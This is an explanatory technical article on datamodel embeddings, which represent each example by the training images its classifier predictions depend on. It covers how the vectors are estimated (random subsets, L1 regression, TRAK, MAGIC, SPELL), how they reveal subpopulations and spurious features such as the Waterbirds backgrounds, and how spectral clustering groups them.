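# Datamodel embeddings: finding subpopulations in data and comparing learning algorithms

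## What a datamodel embedding is

An image classifier learns from a training set, a collection of photographs with known labels, and then assigns labels to new photographs. A datamodel embedding describes one photograph by the training data its classification depends on, using a list with one number for each training example. A number far from zero means that including that example in training tends to change the prediction, and zero means that it makes no difference. The early experiments used images, but the idea can apply to other kinds of data. Researchers compute these embeddings mainly to find groups of examples that a model handles for the same reason, when nobody has labelled the groups.

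Accuracy figures do not reveal groups of this kind. A classifier may correctly label two photographs "spider", one because of the animal's shape and the other because of the web behind it, but the test set records only the animal. Someone who already suspected that webs mattered could tag them by hand, while datamodel embeddings can group the photographs before anyone has that suspicion. If models classify some photographs by their webs, those predictions should depend on the same training photographs, the ones with webs, so their embeddings should be similar.

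*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) introduced the datamodel and its use as an embedding. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) used the embedding to compare two ways of training a model, by looking for examples whose predictions depend on different training data under each.

### Predicting an output from the training subset

Let S be the training set, with d examples. A learning algorithm is the full procedure for turning a training set into a model, including the network's architecture, the optimizer that adjusts its parameters, the augmentation (such as random cropping and flipping of images) and the random initialization. Running the same algorithm twice on the same data with different random seeds often produces models that have nearly equal accuracy but disagree on individual examples. A datamodel therefore describes a model class, which is the distribution of models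 that one learning algorithm produces over random seeds and training subsets. A quirk of one particular trained network may not show up in a datamodel at all.

Fix a target example x, and suppose the learning algorithm trains on only a subset S′ of the training set. The indicator vector 1_S′ has d entries, where entry i is 1 if S′ contains training example i and 0 otherwise. It contains no information about what the training images look like.

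The output to predict, f(x, S′), measures how well a model trained on S′ does on x. Ilyas and colleagues use the correct-class margin, which is the logit for the correct class minus the highest logit for any other class. (Logits are a network's raw outputs before their conversion into probabilities.) The margin is positive when the model classifies x correctly and negative when it makes a mistake. Recording only right or wrong works badly because the result may never change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, over 30% of the test images were either always right or always wrong across all the models, so a regression would have had no variation to explain for those images. Margins still vary in such cases. They also suit least-squares fitting because, unlike probabilities and cross-entropy losses, they are roughly normally distributed over repeated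 training runs on one subset.

A datamodel is a function that predicts f(x, S′) from the indicator vector alone. It could be any function. The one that Ilyas and colleagues use is linear:

E[f(x, S′)] ≈ θ · 1_S′ + θ₀

Here E is the average over the randomness of training, θ is a vector of d weights and θ₀ is a constant. The product θ · 1_S′ adds up the weights of the training examples in S′. To find θ, one trains many models on random subsets and regresses their margins on the indicator vectors. This takes a lot of compute, and the resulting θ also depends on the size of the subsets.

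If each training example enters the subset independently with the same probability, the best-fitting weight for example i is the average, over random subsets, of the output with i in the training set minus the output without it. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*. A weight of 0.6 therefore means that adding the image raises the margin by 0.6 on average, over training sets that may or may not contain similar images. Ilyas and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the weights, because they assume that most training examples have no effect on a given target. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero.

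### Reading the weights as a description

The datamodel embedding of an example x is the vector of fitted parameters θ, used to represent x rather than only to make predictions. It has one coordinate per training example, so with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each image is represented by a vector of 50,000 coordinates. The embedding omits the constant θ₀ because it doesn't correspond to any one training example.

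The vectors seem to describe the images. Ilyas and colleagues found that the training images with the largest positive weights for a CIFAR-10 test image generally looked similar to it and belonged to the same class, while those with the most negative weights were similar-looking images of other classes. These training images also affect the models' predictions. From a sample of 300 test images, the researchers estimated that for about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (0.4% of the training set) is enough to make the models misclassify the test image on average.

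The vectors are easy to compare because each coordinate has a fixed meaning. Coordinate 17 is the weight of training image 17, whichever target example the vector describes. As Shah and colleagues point out, this also holds across learning algorithms, but only if they use the same training set. One can compare a neural network's vector for x with a decision tree's vector for x, coordinate by coordinate, even though a decision tree has no internal representation. The more usual embeddings, which come from the layer just before a network's output, have no shared axes, so comparing two networks with them requires aligning the embeddings first.

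If two target examples depend on disjoint sets of training examples, their vectors are orthogonal, because no coordinate is nonzero in both, so every term of their dot product is zero. But orthogonal vectors can also share training examples. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) use the same two training examples and are orthogonal because the products cancel. Disjoint training examples also do not prove that the model classifies the two targets for different reasons. Two test photographs might each have its own near-duplicate in the training set. If most of the weight in each vector is on that near-duplicate, the photographs can look unrelated even if the model relies on a spider web to classify both.

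### An example with four training images

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a toy case with made-up numbers. Suppose that only four training images matter, all of them spiders. Images z1 and z2 show spiders on webs, z3 and z4 spiders on leaves. Four test images, a to d, also show spiders, and their datamodels have these weights:

| Test image | z1 (web) | z2 (web) | z3 (leaf) | z4 (leaf) | Predicted drop without z1 and z2 | Predicted drop without z3 and z4 |
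|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| c | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| d | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

A common measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. The dot product of a and b is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.60, and each vector has length √0.62, so the cosine is 0.60/0.62, or 0.97. For a and c, the dot product is 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11, and the cosine is 0.18. The cosine is also 0.97 for c and d, and 0.18 for every other pair. The test images therefore fall into two groups, {a, b} and {c, d}, although nobody tagged the webs or leaves in them.

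The last two columns are predictions about retraining. Because the datamodel is linear, the predicted drop in margin from removing some training images is the sum of their weights. Removing z1 and z2 should lower the margin by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 on image a, but only by 0.1 on image c. Suppose the constant θ₀ is −0.5 for both. With all four training images, each has a predicted margin of 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so models should classify both correctly. Without z1 and z2, the predicted margin on a falls to −0.4, so models should misclassify it, while the margin on c falls only to 0.6, so they should still classify it correctly.

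Retraining could refute that claim, which is the main reason to prefer this grouping to one based on appearance. The vectors show that a and b depend on z1 and z2, but they don't establish that the web is the reason, because those two photographs might also have the species or the lighting in common. A person or another program has to name the shared feature, and then a separate test has to check it.

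### Subpopulations and spurious features

A group such as {a, b} is a subpopulation, a group of examples that share a feature, whether or not anyone has labelled it. Any large collection of photographs has many subpopulations, which are harmless in themselves but cause problems when the shared feature is spurious, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. For example, most photographs with a web in them may show spiders, but a photograph of an empty web does not. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes such features as predictive on average but not causally related to the label, and gives image backgrounds, textures and rare words in text as examples. A model that relies on these features can have high average accuracy and still do very badly on particular subpopulations.

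The Waterbirds dataset is an example. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is "waterbird" for seabirds and waterfowl and "landbird" for everything else. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background and 95% of the landbirds have a land background, so the background predicts the label well even though the label depends only on the bird. Label and background together define four subpopulations. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists their sizes as 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

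Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on these 4,795 images with standard training. It reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. The average stays high because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up just over 1% of that data, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose only about one percentage point of average accuracy.

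The groups in Waterbirds are known, which makes the dataset useful for checking methods that are supposed to find groups without labels. We can also predict roughly what the embeddings should look like if models rely on the background. A test image of a waterbird on land should get positive weights from the few training waterbirds on land and negative weights from landbirds on land, since training on those leads models to associate forest with "landbird". A test image of a waterbird on water should get most of its positive weight from the 1,057 training waterbirds on water. The embeddings of these two images would point in quite different directions even though the images have the same label. The background is the spurious feature that the dataset's makers put in, but it may not be the only one.

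### How well the linear form holds

Ilyas and colleagues removed selected sets of training images, retrained the model, and compared the change in each target's margin with the sum of the removed images' weights. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite images labeled by land use.

These are strong results, but each correlation pools all the target images and all the removed sets, which ranged from 10 to 1,280 images. Removing more images tends to have a larger effect, and that alone raises a pooled correlation. The linear datamodeling score avoids this pooling. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes it as the correlation, for a single target, between two rankings of random training subsets of a fixed size, one by predicted output and the other by actual output after retraining. These correlations are then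 averaged over targets.

Saunshi and colleagues partly explain why a sum of fixed weights can predict the result of training a deep network. Their explanation relies on noise stability, the degree to which the output on x agrees between two random training sets that partly overlap. They show that if stability is high, the best linear fit misses at most a small share of the output's mean square. Stability, which has a maximum of 1, exceeded 0.9 for about 44% of the 1,000 test examples they examined. For examples with margins near zero, stability was low and the linear fit was worse. This is a limitation, because a small change in the training data can flip the classification of those examples. The explanation is also weaker than it looks, because the mean square includes the average output. An example with a large, steady margin therefore scores well even if the weights account for little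 of the variation around that average.

A linear datamodel cannot represent training examples whose effects depend on one another. Suppose each of two near-identical images appears independently in half of the random training subsets, and models classify a target correctly (output 1) if at least one of the images is present and wrongly (output 0) otherwise. The output is always 1 when the first image is present and averages 0.5 when it is absent, so that image's weight is 0.5, and by symmetry so is the other's. If a second target is classified correctly only when both images are present, its output averages 0.5 with the first image and is 0 without it, so both weights are again 0.5. The two targets therefore have identical embeddings, and the datamodel predicts that removing one image from the full training set lowers either output by 0.5. In fact, the removal leaves the first target's output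 at 1 and lowers the second's from 1 to 0.

How often this matters depends on the data. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) fitted a datamodel that allows for joint effects among many groups of training examples. On a reasoning task that they designed to contain strong interactions, its normalized prediction error was 0.071, compared with 0.669 for the linear datamodel. The gain was smaller when they fine-tuned a language model on subsets of examples about sport and music, where the share of variance explained on unseen subsets rose from 0.579 to 0.668, with a fair amount of variation between data splits. For a classifier of news stories, the best of their models barely improved on the linear one at estimating average contributions, with a median relative error of 0.163 compared with 0.170.

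## Computing the vectors: subsets, regression and cheaper estimates

A linear datamodel for CIFAR-10 has 50,000 weights, and estimating them from retraining results requires training a very large number of models. This is feasible only because the same models can be reused for every target example. Running a trained model on another image takes almost no compute, so Ilyas and colleagues trained one pool of models and used it to compute embeddings for all 60,000 images in the dataset.

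### From random subsets to sparse vectors

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a subsampling fraction α, the share of the training set that each model will see, and draw m random subsets of that size. With α = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 subset has 25,000 images.
2. Train one model from scratch on each subset, always with the same learning algorithm.
3. Run every model on every target example and record the correct-class margins. The regression needs only these margins and the lists of images in each subset, so there is no need to keep the models.
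4. For each target example, fit a linear regression that predicts its margins from the subsets' indicator vectors.

Leaving out the constant, the regression in step 4 looks for the weight vector w that minimizes

(1/m) Σᵢ (w · 1_Sᵢ − f(x, Sᵢ))² + λ‖w‖₁

where Sᵢ is the i-th subset and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The first term is the prediction error. The second is the penalty on the size of the weights, known as the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. If λ is too small, the weights fit the noise in these particular training runs, and if it is too large, real effects disappear. Ilyas and colleagues chose λ separately for each target. They tried 100 values, kept the one that best predicted the margins of 50,000 held-out models, and then refitted with all the models. This matters a great deal: with no penalty, 300,000 models gave worse predictions on new subsets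 than 10,000 models with a well-chosen λ.

The objective changes slightly when the target x is itself a training image. The regression then ignores every subset that contains x:

(1/m) Σᵢ 1{x ∉ Sᵢ} (w · 1_Sᵢ − f(x, Sᵢ))² + λ‖w‖₁

The factor 1{x ∉ Sᵢ} is 1 if the subset leaves x out and 0 otherwise. A model trained on x will usually classify it correctly whatever else is in the subset, so its margin reveals little about how the other images affect x. At α = 0.5 this rule discards half of the models. It also forces the weight of x on itself to zero, because x appears in none of the remaining subsets. An exact copy of x in the test set would have a large weight on x, so the two copies would have different embeddings, which matters when grouping training and test images together.

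One reason to record margins is that they are roughly normally distributed. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained 200 models on one fixed subset and tested, for each CIFAR-10 test image, whether the outputs followed a normal distribution. The test rejected normality for almost every image when the output was correctness, the probability of the correct class or cross-entropy loss. For margins, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be for normal data. The researchers call this check a heuristic, and a direct comparison further on is better evidence for margins.

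For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 300,000 models at α = 0.5, 750,000 at α = 0.2 and 1.5 million at α = 0.1, so that each training image appears in about 150,000 models at each α. A model at α = 0.5 took 17 seconds to train on one A100, a data-center GPU, so 300,000 models take about 1,400 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on a machine with eight GPUs. The regression input at α = 0.5 fills about 60 gigabytes, and standard solvers either ran out of memory or took too long, so the team wrote its own solver, which fits the datamodels for the whole test set in one pass. This procedure was feasible because the network was small and the images were only 32 pixels wide, but it would be infeasible for a model that takes a day to train.

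### How α sets the size of the groups

The target might be a photograph of a plane against a blue sky, with many similar photographs in the training set. If α is close to 1, every subset contains plenty of them, so every model does well on the target, and the margin hardly varies. The regression then gives almost no weight to any of the similar photographs, even though removing all of them would have a large effect. With a smaller α, some subsets contain very few of them. Models trained on those subsets have a lower margin on the target, and the regression divides the group's effect among its members.

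Ilyas and colleagues make the opposite argument for an unusual photograph that models classify correctly only because of a few training images. With a small α, those few are usually missing along with most of the training set, so the regression cannot easily separate the effect of their absence from the effect of the other missing images. A large α keeps most of the training set in place, which makes the effect of removing those few easier to detect.

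We can quantify the first argument by extending the previous section's example of two near-identical images, either of which is enough for a correct classification. Suppose there are g interchangeable images instead of two, and each enters the subset independently with probability α. Adding one of them changes the output from 0 to 1 only when the other g − 1 are all absent, so its weight is (1 − α)^(g−1). At α = 0.5, the weight is 0.5 with two images but only about 0.000002 with 20, which is too small to distinguish from zero with any realistic number of models. Lowering α to 0.1 raises the weight with 20 images to 0.14.

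A small α causes a different distortion by making a group's total weight too large. At α = 0.1, the weights of the 20 images add up to 2.7 and those of the pair to 1.8, although removing either group from the full training set lowers the output by exactly 1. The weights add up to 1 at α = 0.5 for the pair and at about α = 0.15 for the group of 20. So weights computed at an α that reveals a group may not correctly predict the effect of removing it.

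Ilyas and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the subpopulations were known. The training set had 125 examples, each with 150 on/off features. Each feature was on in 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of examples. The examples with a given feature on form a subpopulation, and these subpopulations overlap. The labels were a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and the learning algorithm was ordinary linear regression. The researchers fitted datamodels from a million random subsets, enough to make sampling error negligible. Then, for each feature, they removed every training example that had it on, refitted the regression, and compared the change in its predictions on held-out examples with the change that the datamodels predicted. The correlation between the two was highest at small α for common features and at large α for rare ones.

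That agrees with the argument, but the setting is far simpler than a neural network, and the pattern is less consistent on real photographs. For one CIFAR-10 test image, datamodels with α = 0.1 found a set of near-duplicates in the training set that those with α = 0.5 missed, and for other images the reverse was true. The formula above suggests one reason a small α might find near-duplicates better, even though a large α should favor small groups. With ten interchangeable copies, each has a weight of 0.39 at α = 0.1 but only 0.002 at α = 0.5, so even ten copies among 50,000 images are enough to hide the effect of any one of them.

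A small α also changes which models the embedding describes. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 93.0% with the full training set, 89.6% at α = 0.5, 81.6% at α = 0.2 and 71.6% at α = 0.1. The groups in an α = 0.1 embedding reflect how these weaker models behave, and a model trained on all the data may rely on other features. It is safest to compute embeddings at more than one α, if compute allows, and to check any group by retraining on nearly the full dataset.

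### How many models are enough

Few projects can train 300,000 models. On Waterbirds, Shah and colleagues found that embeddings from 5,000 models had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with embeddings from 50,000. This is encouraging, but Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, each with one weight in the datamodel, so 5,000 models is about one per weight. The same ratio on CIFAR-10 would require about 50,000 models. Some targets' vectors may also be much less stable than the average suggests.

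Ilyas and colleagues showed that the choice of output and estimator can matter more than the number of models. They started from an older method by Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, who estimated a training image's influence on a target as the share of models trained with the image that classify the target correctly, minus the same share for models trained without it. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, with subsets of half the training set, these differences converge to the weights of an ordinary least-squares fit, up to a constant factor, as the number of models grows. The older estimates are therefore datamodels that predict correctness instead of margins and are fitted without a penalty, and researchers can test them on new subsets like any other datamodel.

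The researchers then changed one thing at a time. The rank correlation in the table is between predicted and actual outputs. The last column shows how well the predictions separate models that classify the target correctly from models that don't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Estimator | Output | Models | Rank correlation | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Correctness | 25,000 | 0.028 | 0.529 |
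| Difference of means | Correctness | 100,000 | 0.053 | 0.555 |
| Difference of means | Margin | 100,000 | 0.213 | 0.653 |
| L1-penalized regression | Margin | 100,000 | 0.320 | 0.724 |

Training four times as many models added 0.025 to the correlation. Switching from correctness to margins added 0.160, and penalized regression added another 0.107. Regressions fitted to margins even predicted correctness better than those fitted to correctness. The size of each gain may depend on the order of the changes, but on these figures someone with a fixed budget should use margins and a penalty before training more models.

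The correlation of 0.320 is calculated differently from the figure of over 0.99 that Ilyas and colleagues report for predicted and actual margins on new subsets. The higher figure pools all the test images, so part of it comes from predicting which images are easy and which are hard. It also compares each prediction with the average of 100 models trained on the same subset. The 0.320 averages the correlations for individual test images, which is closer to what matters for an embedding, because an embedding has to capture how the prediction for one image varies with the training data.

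When all targets share one pool of models, the errors in their weight vectors are correlated, and adding more targets does not fix this. For example, a model that happens to do unusually well on dogs does so on many dog photographs at once, so the weight vectors for those photographs share errors. Ilyas and colleagues raise this as a problem for estimating the weights. It is also a problem for grouping, because shared errors could make two embeddings look more alike than they should. Fitting the vectors twice, on two separate pools of models, would show which similarities persist.

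### TRAK: replacing the network with a simpler model

An influence function estimates how much a model's output on a target would change if a training example counted slightly less. It avoids retraining by using gradients, the derivatives of the model's output or loss with respect to its parameters. The classical formula works well for models such as logistic regression, where the loss is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, and in practice the formula often gives poor predictions of what retraining would produce.

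Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, get around this by replacing the trained network with a logistic regression that behaves similarly near the end of training. Their method has five steps:

1. **Linearize the model.** For each example, take the output log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. Approximate it as a linear function of the parameters around their final values. The network then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the examples.
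2. **Shorten the gradients.** A gradient has one entry per parameter, which can mean millions or billions of entries. Multiplying it by a random matrix gives a much shorter vector φ, and this approximately preserves the dot products between gradients.
3. **Apply the formula for logistic regression.** The scores for a target x are φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀQ. The rows of Φ are the shortened gradients of the training examples, and Q is a diagonal matrix with the entry 1 − pᵢ for training example i.
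4. **Average over several models.** Train each one on a random subset of the training set, and average Q and the rest of the formula separately before multiplying them.
5. **Remove small scores.** Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set those that would cross zero to zero. Cross-validation sets the amount.

In the formula, a training example gets a high score if its gradient points in a similar direction to the target's, after a correction for directions common across the training set. The factor 1 − pᵢ lowers the scores of training examples that the model fits with near certainty.

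Park and colleagues tested TRAK with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and with a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question. They measured the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the average per-target rank correlation described in the previous section. TRAK scored as well as datamodels while using, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. Its scores also correlated with the datamodel weights, while the other methods' scores did not. This result is more relevant for embeddings, because two vectors can predict equally well and still differ in many coordinates. Other researchers have since repeated an algorithm comparison using TRAK instead of datamodels, as a later section describes.

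### Exact influence and its cheaper versions

The most accurate recent estimator, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), works through the training run itself instead of replacing the network. It attaches a weight wᵢ to the loss of each training example. Ordinary training gives every example a weight of 1, and setting wᵢ to 0 removes example i. The trained model's output on a target is then a function of the weights, and MAGIC calculates the exact derivative of this function where all the weights equal 1. It starts from the trained model and works backwards through the updates, adding up each weight's contribution at each step. The result is a vector with one coordinate per training example, like a datamodel.

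On CIFAR-10, with a random 1% of the training set removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, while existing methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. *Bergson* (2026) describes an open-source library that implements MAGIC and two approximate methods, SOURCE and EK-FAC. Its developers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2, checked the predictions against 400 retrained models, and got scores comparable to the published ones for all three methods.

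These scores do not show that MAGIC gives better embeddings than TRAK or datamodels, because they come from different tests. Park and colleagues removed half of the training set, while the MAGIC results are for removing 1%, and MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom also fix the random initialization and the order of the data, so that only the training set differs between runs. They predict what one particular model would have done, whereas TRAK and datamodels estimate the average over many training runs. TRAK's low score in their comparison may be partly because it was tested on predicting a single run.

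Training randomness greatly lowers the measured correlation in the usual version of the test. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* gives a formula for this effect. If r is the ratio of the variance from training randomness to the variance from the choice of subset, and each subset has R retrained models, then the measured correlation is the true one divided by √(1 + r/R). For the median CIFAR-10 target, r was 3.43, so a perfect estimator would score only about 0.48 with one model per subset and 0.77 with the five that Park and colleagues used. The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation shrinks in much the same way. An LDS is hard to interpret without knowing both the share of data removed and the number of models per subset.

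MAGIC's main drawback is that each target needs its own pass back through training, which takes as much compute as three to five training runs. For one target, this is much less compute than TRAK needs. For the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, it is equivalent to between 30,000 and 50,000 training runs, and the vectors describe only a single model. Averaging over ten random seeds would take about as many runs as the original datamodels.

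*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can return the influence vector of any weighted combination of targets. The paper's two methods, MAGE and SPELL, measure a limited number of combinations and approximate each target's vector from the results. Each backward pass requires one extra forward pass. MAGE minimizes the total error over all targets, so targets with long vectors dominate, while SPELL treats all targets equally. The table shows the average LDS over 500 targets for MAGE and SPELL with 100 backward passes each and for MAGIC with 500.

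| Model and data | Removed | MAGE | SPELL | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2-style model on short stories | 1% | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.995 |
| GPT-2-style model on short stories | 5% | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.996 |

MAGE recovered the few long vectors well and many short ones badly, so it scored low on CIFAR-10 even though its error for the whole table of influences was only 16% of the table's overall size. Researchers usually scale embeddings to equal length before grouping them, so SPELL's criterion is the better one here. In the approximation that Chen and colleagues use to derive SPELL, a target's LDS is roughly the cosine between its estimated and exact vectors, so a score of 0.45 would mean that the typical vector is far from the exact one. The estimated vectors also all lie in the space that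 the 100 measurements span, so later analysis could find at most 100 independent directions in them.

In *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025) also follow the training run, but they estimate how each example's influence changes from step to step and add up the changes. When they compared their estimates with brute-force retraining, the estimates were more accurate than those of earlier methods. But they compared only the 30 most influential training examples, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy on the thousands of smaller coordinates in an embedding.

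### What a substitute changes in an embedding

The L1 penalty makes datamodel vectors sparse, as does TRAK's last step. Vectors from MAGIC, or from TRAK without that step, are dense, with a nonzero value in almost every coordinate, so tiny errors add up. In the previous section's toy example, test images a and b had a cosine of 0.97. Suppose each vector has 50,000 coordinates, and each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, which is negligible next to weights of 0.5 and 0.6. The dot product stays near 0.60, but the squared length of each vector rises from 0.62 to about 1.87, and the cosine falls to 0.32. Thresholding removes most of this noise but may also remove many small weights that together represent a large group. Influence embeddings, which a later section uses to find error groups, deal with the problem by compressing the scores into a much shorter vector.

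An estimate that takes less compute may also describe one trained model instead of a model class. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the data order by swapping two training images. The influence score of one of them changed a great deal. Influence functions, TRAK and an older gradient method called TracIn each selected inconsistent sets of influential examples across random seeds. The experiment was small, but it is a good reason not to build an embedding from a single checkpoint (one saved state of a model) when the question is about a learning algorithm. For a question about one deployed model, averaging over other models would only obscure the answer.

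Averaging over training runs also hides how much an example's effect varies between runs. Panda and colleagues describe two training examples, where removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points and removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average effect is the same, so a datamodel of accuracy would give both the same weight.

Exact influence also requires smooth training, in which a small change to the weights of the training examples causes only a small change in the derivatives. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the scores then ignore the data from those steps. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which applies MAGIC while a model acquires new capabilities, also finds that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe.

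MAGIC may also differ from datamodels in how it weights members of large groups. Ilyas and colleagues show that a datamodel weight is approximately the slope of the expected output when every training example has probability α of being included. MAGIC measures a slope with the whole training set in place, which resembles α close to 1. If the plane-on-blue-sky argument also applies here, MAGIC should give very little weight to each member of a large, redundant group, which is often the kind of group that someone looking for a spurious background wants to find. A high LDS for removing 1% of the data at random would not reveal this weakness, because such a removal almost never takes out a whole group.

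| Aim | Method | Resulting vector | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large groups, with models that train in seconds | Datamodels, α of 0.1 to 0.2 | Sparse, describes a model class | The models are less accurate than the full-data model |
| Small groups, with models that train in seconds | Datamodels, α of 0.5 or more | Sparse, describes a model class | Redundant images get almost no weight |
| Many targets, with models too costly to retrain thousands of times | TRAK, averaged over several models | Sparse if thresholded | Scores vary between runs if the average covers too few models |
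| A few predictions of one particular model | MAGIC | Dense, describes one model | Needs smooth training and a separate pass for each target |
| Hundreds of predictions of one particular model | SPELL | Dense, with a limited number of directions | About half of MAGIC's LDS in the tests above |

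## Grouping examples with spectral clustering

A reader can group four test images from a table of cosines, but 1,000 images form almost 500,000 pairs, so an algorithm has to find the groups. Ilyas and colleagues used spectral clustering, a standard method that treats the images as a graph with a weighted link between every pair. It looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links to everything else.

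### From similarities to clusters

The method starts from one embedding θ for each target image and a chosen number of clusters, k.

1. For each pair of images i and j, compute the similarity A_ij = exp(−‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖² / 2σ²). This formula is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. It equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the width σ sets how fast it falls.
2. Treat the similarity matrix A as a graph. Each image is a node, and A_ij is the weight of the link between nodes i and j.
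3. Add up the link weights at each node, put these sums on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute the graph Laplacian, L = D − A.
4. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector has one entry per image, so together they give every image k new coordinates.
5. Run k-means on the new coordinates. This algorithm places k centers, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each center to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

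The fourth step is the least obvious. Give every image i a number vᵢ. As von Luxburg (2007) shows in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*,

vᵀLv = ½ Σᵢⱼ A_ij (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

This is small only if images with strong links between them have nearly equal numbers. Among vectors of a given length, the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues make it smallest, so they are almost constant within each group and change between groups. If the graph consists of k groups with no links between them, L has the eigenvalue 0 exactly k times, and the corresponding eigenvectors are constant on each group.

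The toy example shows this in numbers. With σ² = 0.25, the squared distance between test images a and b is 0.04, so their similarity is exp(−0.04/0.5) = 0.92. The squared distance between a and c is 1.02, which gives 0.13. The similarity is also 0.92 for c and d, and 0.13 for every other pair. An image's similarity to itself cancels out of L, which is:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.18 | −0.92 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
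| b | −0.92 | 1.18 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| c | −0.13 | −0.13 | 1.18 | −0.92 |
| d | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.92 | 1.18 |

The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 0 for any graph, so it doesn't help identify groups. The next eigenvector is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the web images from the leaf images. Multiplying the first row by it gives 1.18 − 0.92 + 0.13 + 0.13 = 0.52, and the other rows give 0.52 or −0.52 with matching signs, so its eigenvalue is 0.52. The vectors that split a pair, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), both have a much larger eigenvalue of 2.11. With k = 2, the new coordinates are (1, 1) for a and b and (1, −1) for c and d, so k-means puts each pair in its own cluster.

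Spectral clustering approximates the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into groups so that the links between groups have little total weight relative to the size of the groups. Without the size term, the best cut often removes a single node. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so spectral clustering uses eigenvectors to solve an easier version in which the group labels can be any real numbers. Von Luxburg warns that the result can be arbitrarily worse than the best cut. For example, on a ladder-shaped graph with 400 nodes and some rungs missing, the best cut goes across the ladder and breaks two links, while the spectral method cuts lengthwise and breaks 100.

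### Why not k-means on the raw vectors

Datamodel embeddings are poorly suited to k-means. On CIFAR-10, each embedding has 50,000 coordinates, one for each training image. Most are zero, and two photographs of the same kind of thing may have few nonzero coordinates in common. Suppose one photograph depends equally on training images z1 and z2, a second on z2 and z3, and a third on z3 and z4. The first and third embeddings are orthogonal, so k-means treats them as being as far apart as unrelated photographs. In the graph, both are fairly strongly linked to the second, so spectral clustering can put all three in one group. Ilyas and colleagues used scikit-learn's *SpectralClustering*, whose documentation recommends the method for clusters that a center and a spread describe poorly.

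The graph is still built on the same distances, though, so two photographs remain unlinked if each depends on its own near-duplicate. A chain of a few in-between photographs may also connect two groups that should be separate. Ilyas and colleagues did not compare the two methods on datamodel embeddings, so the case for spectral clustering here rests on how the algorithms work.

### The CIFAR-10 clusters

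Ilyas and colleagues clustered the CIFAR-10 test images one class at a time, using datamodels with α = 20% and k = 100. They ranked the clusters by their members' average distance from the cluster's center in the embedding space, and showed six random images from each of the tightest clusters. The images in a cluster look alike, and each cluster seems to correspond to a distinct subpopulation of its class. For horses, they also showed the top clusters at α = 10%, 20%, 50% and 75%, but they did not measure how many clusters recur across values of α.

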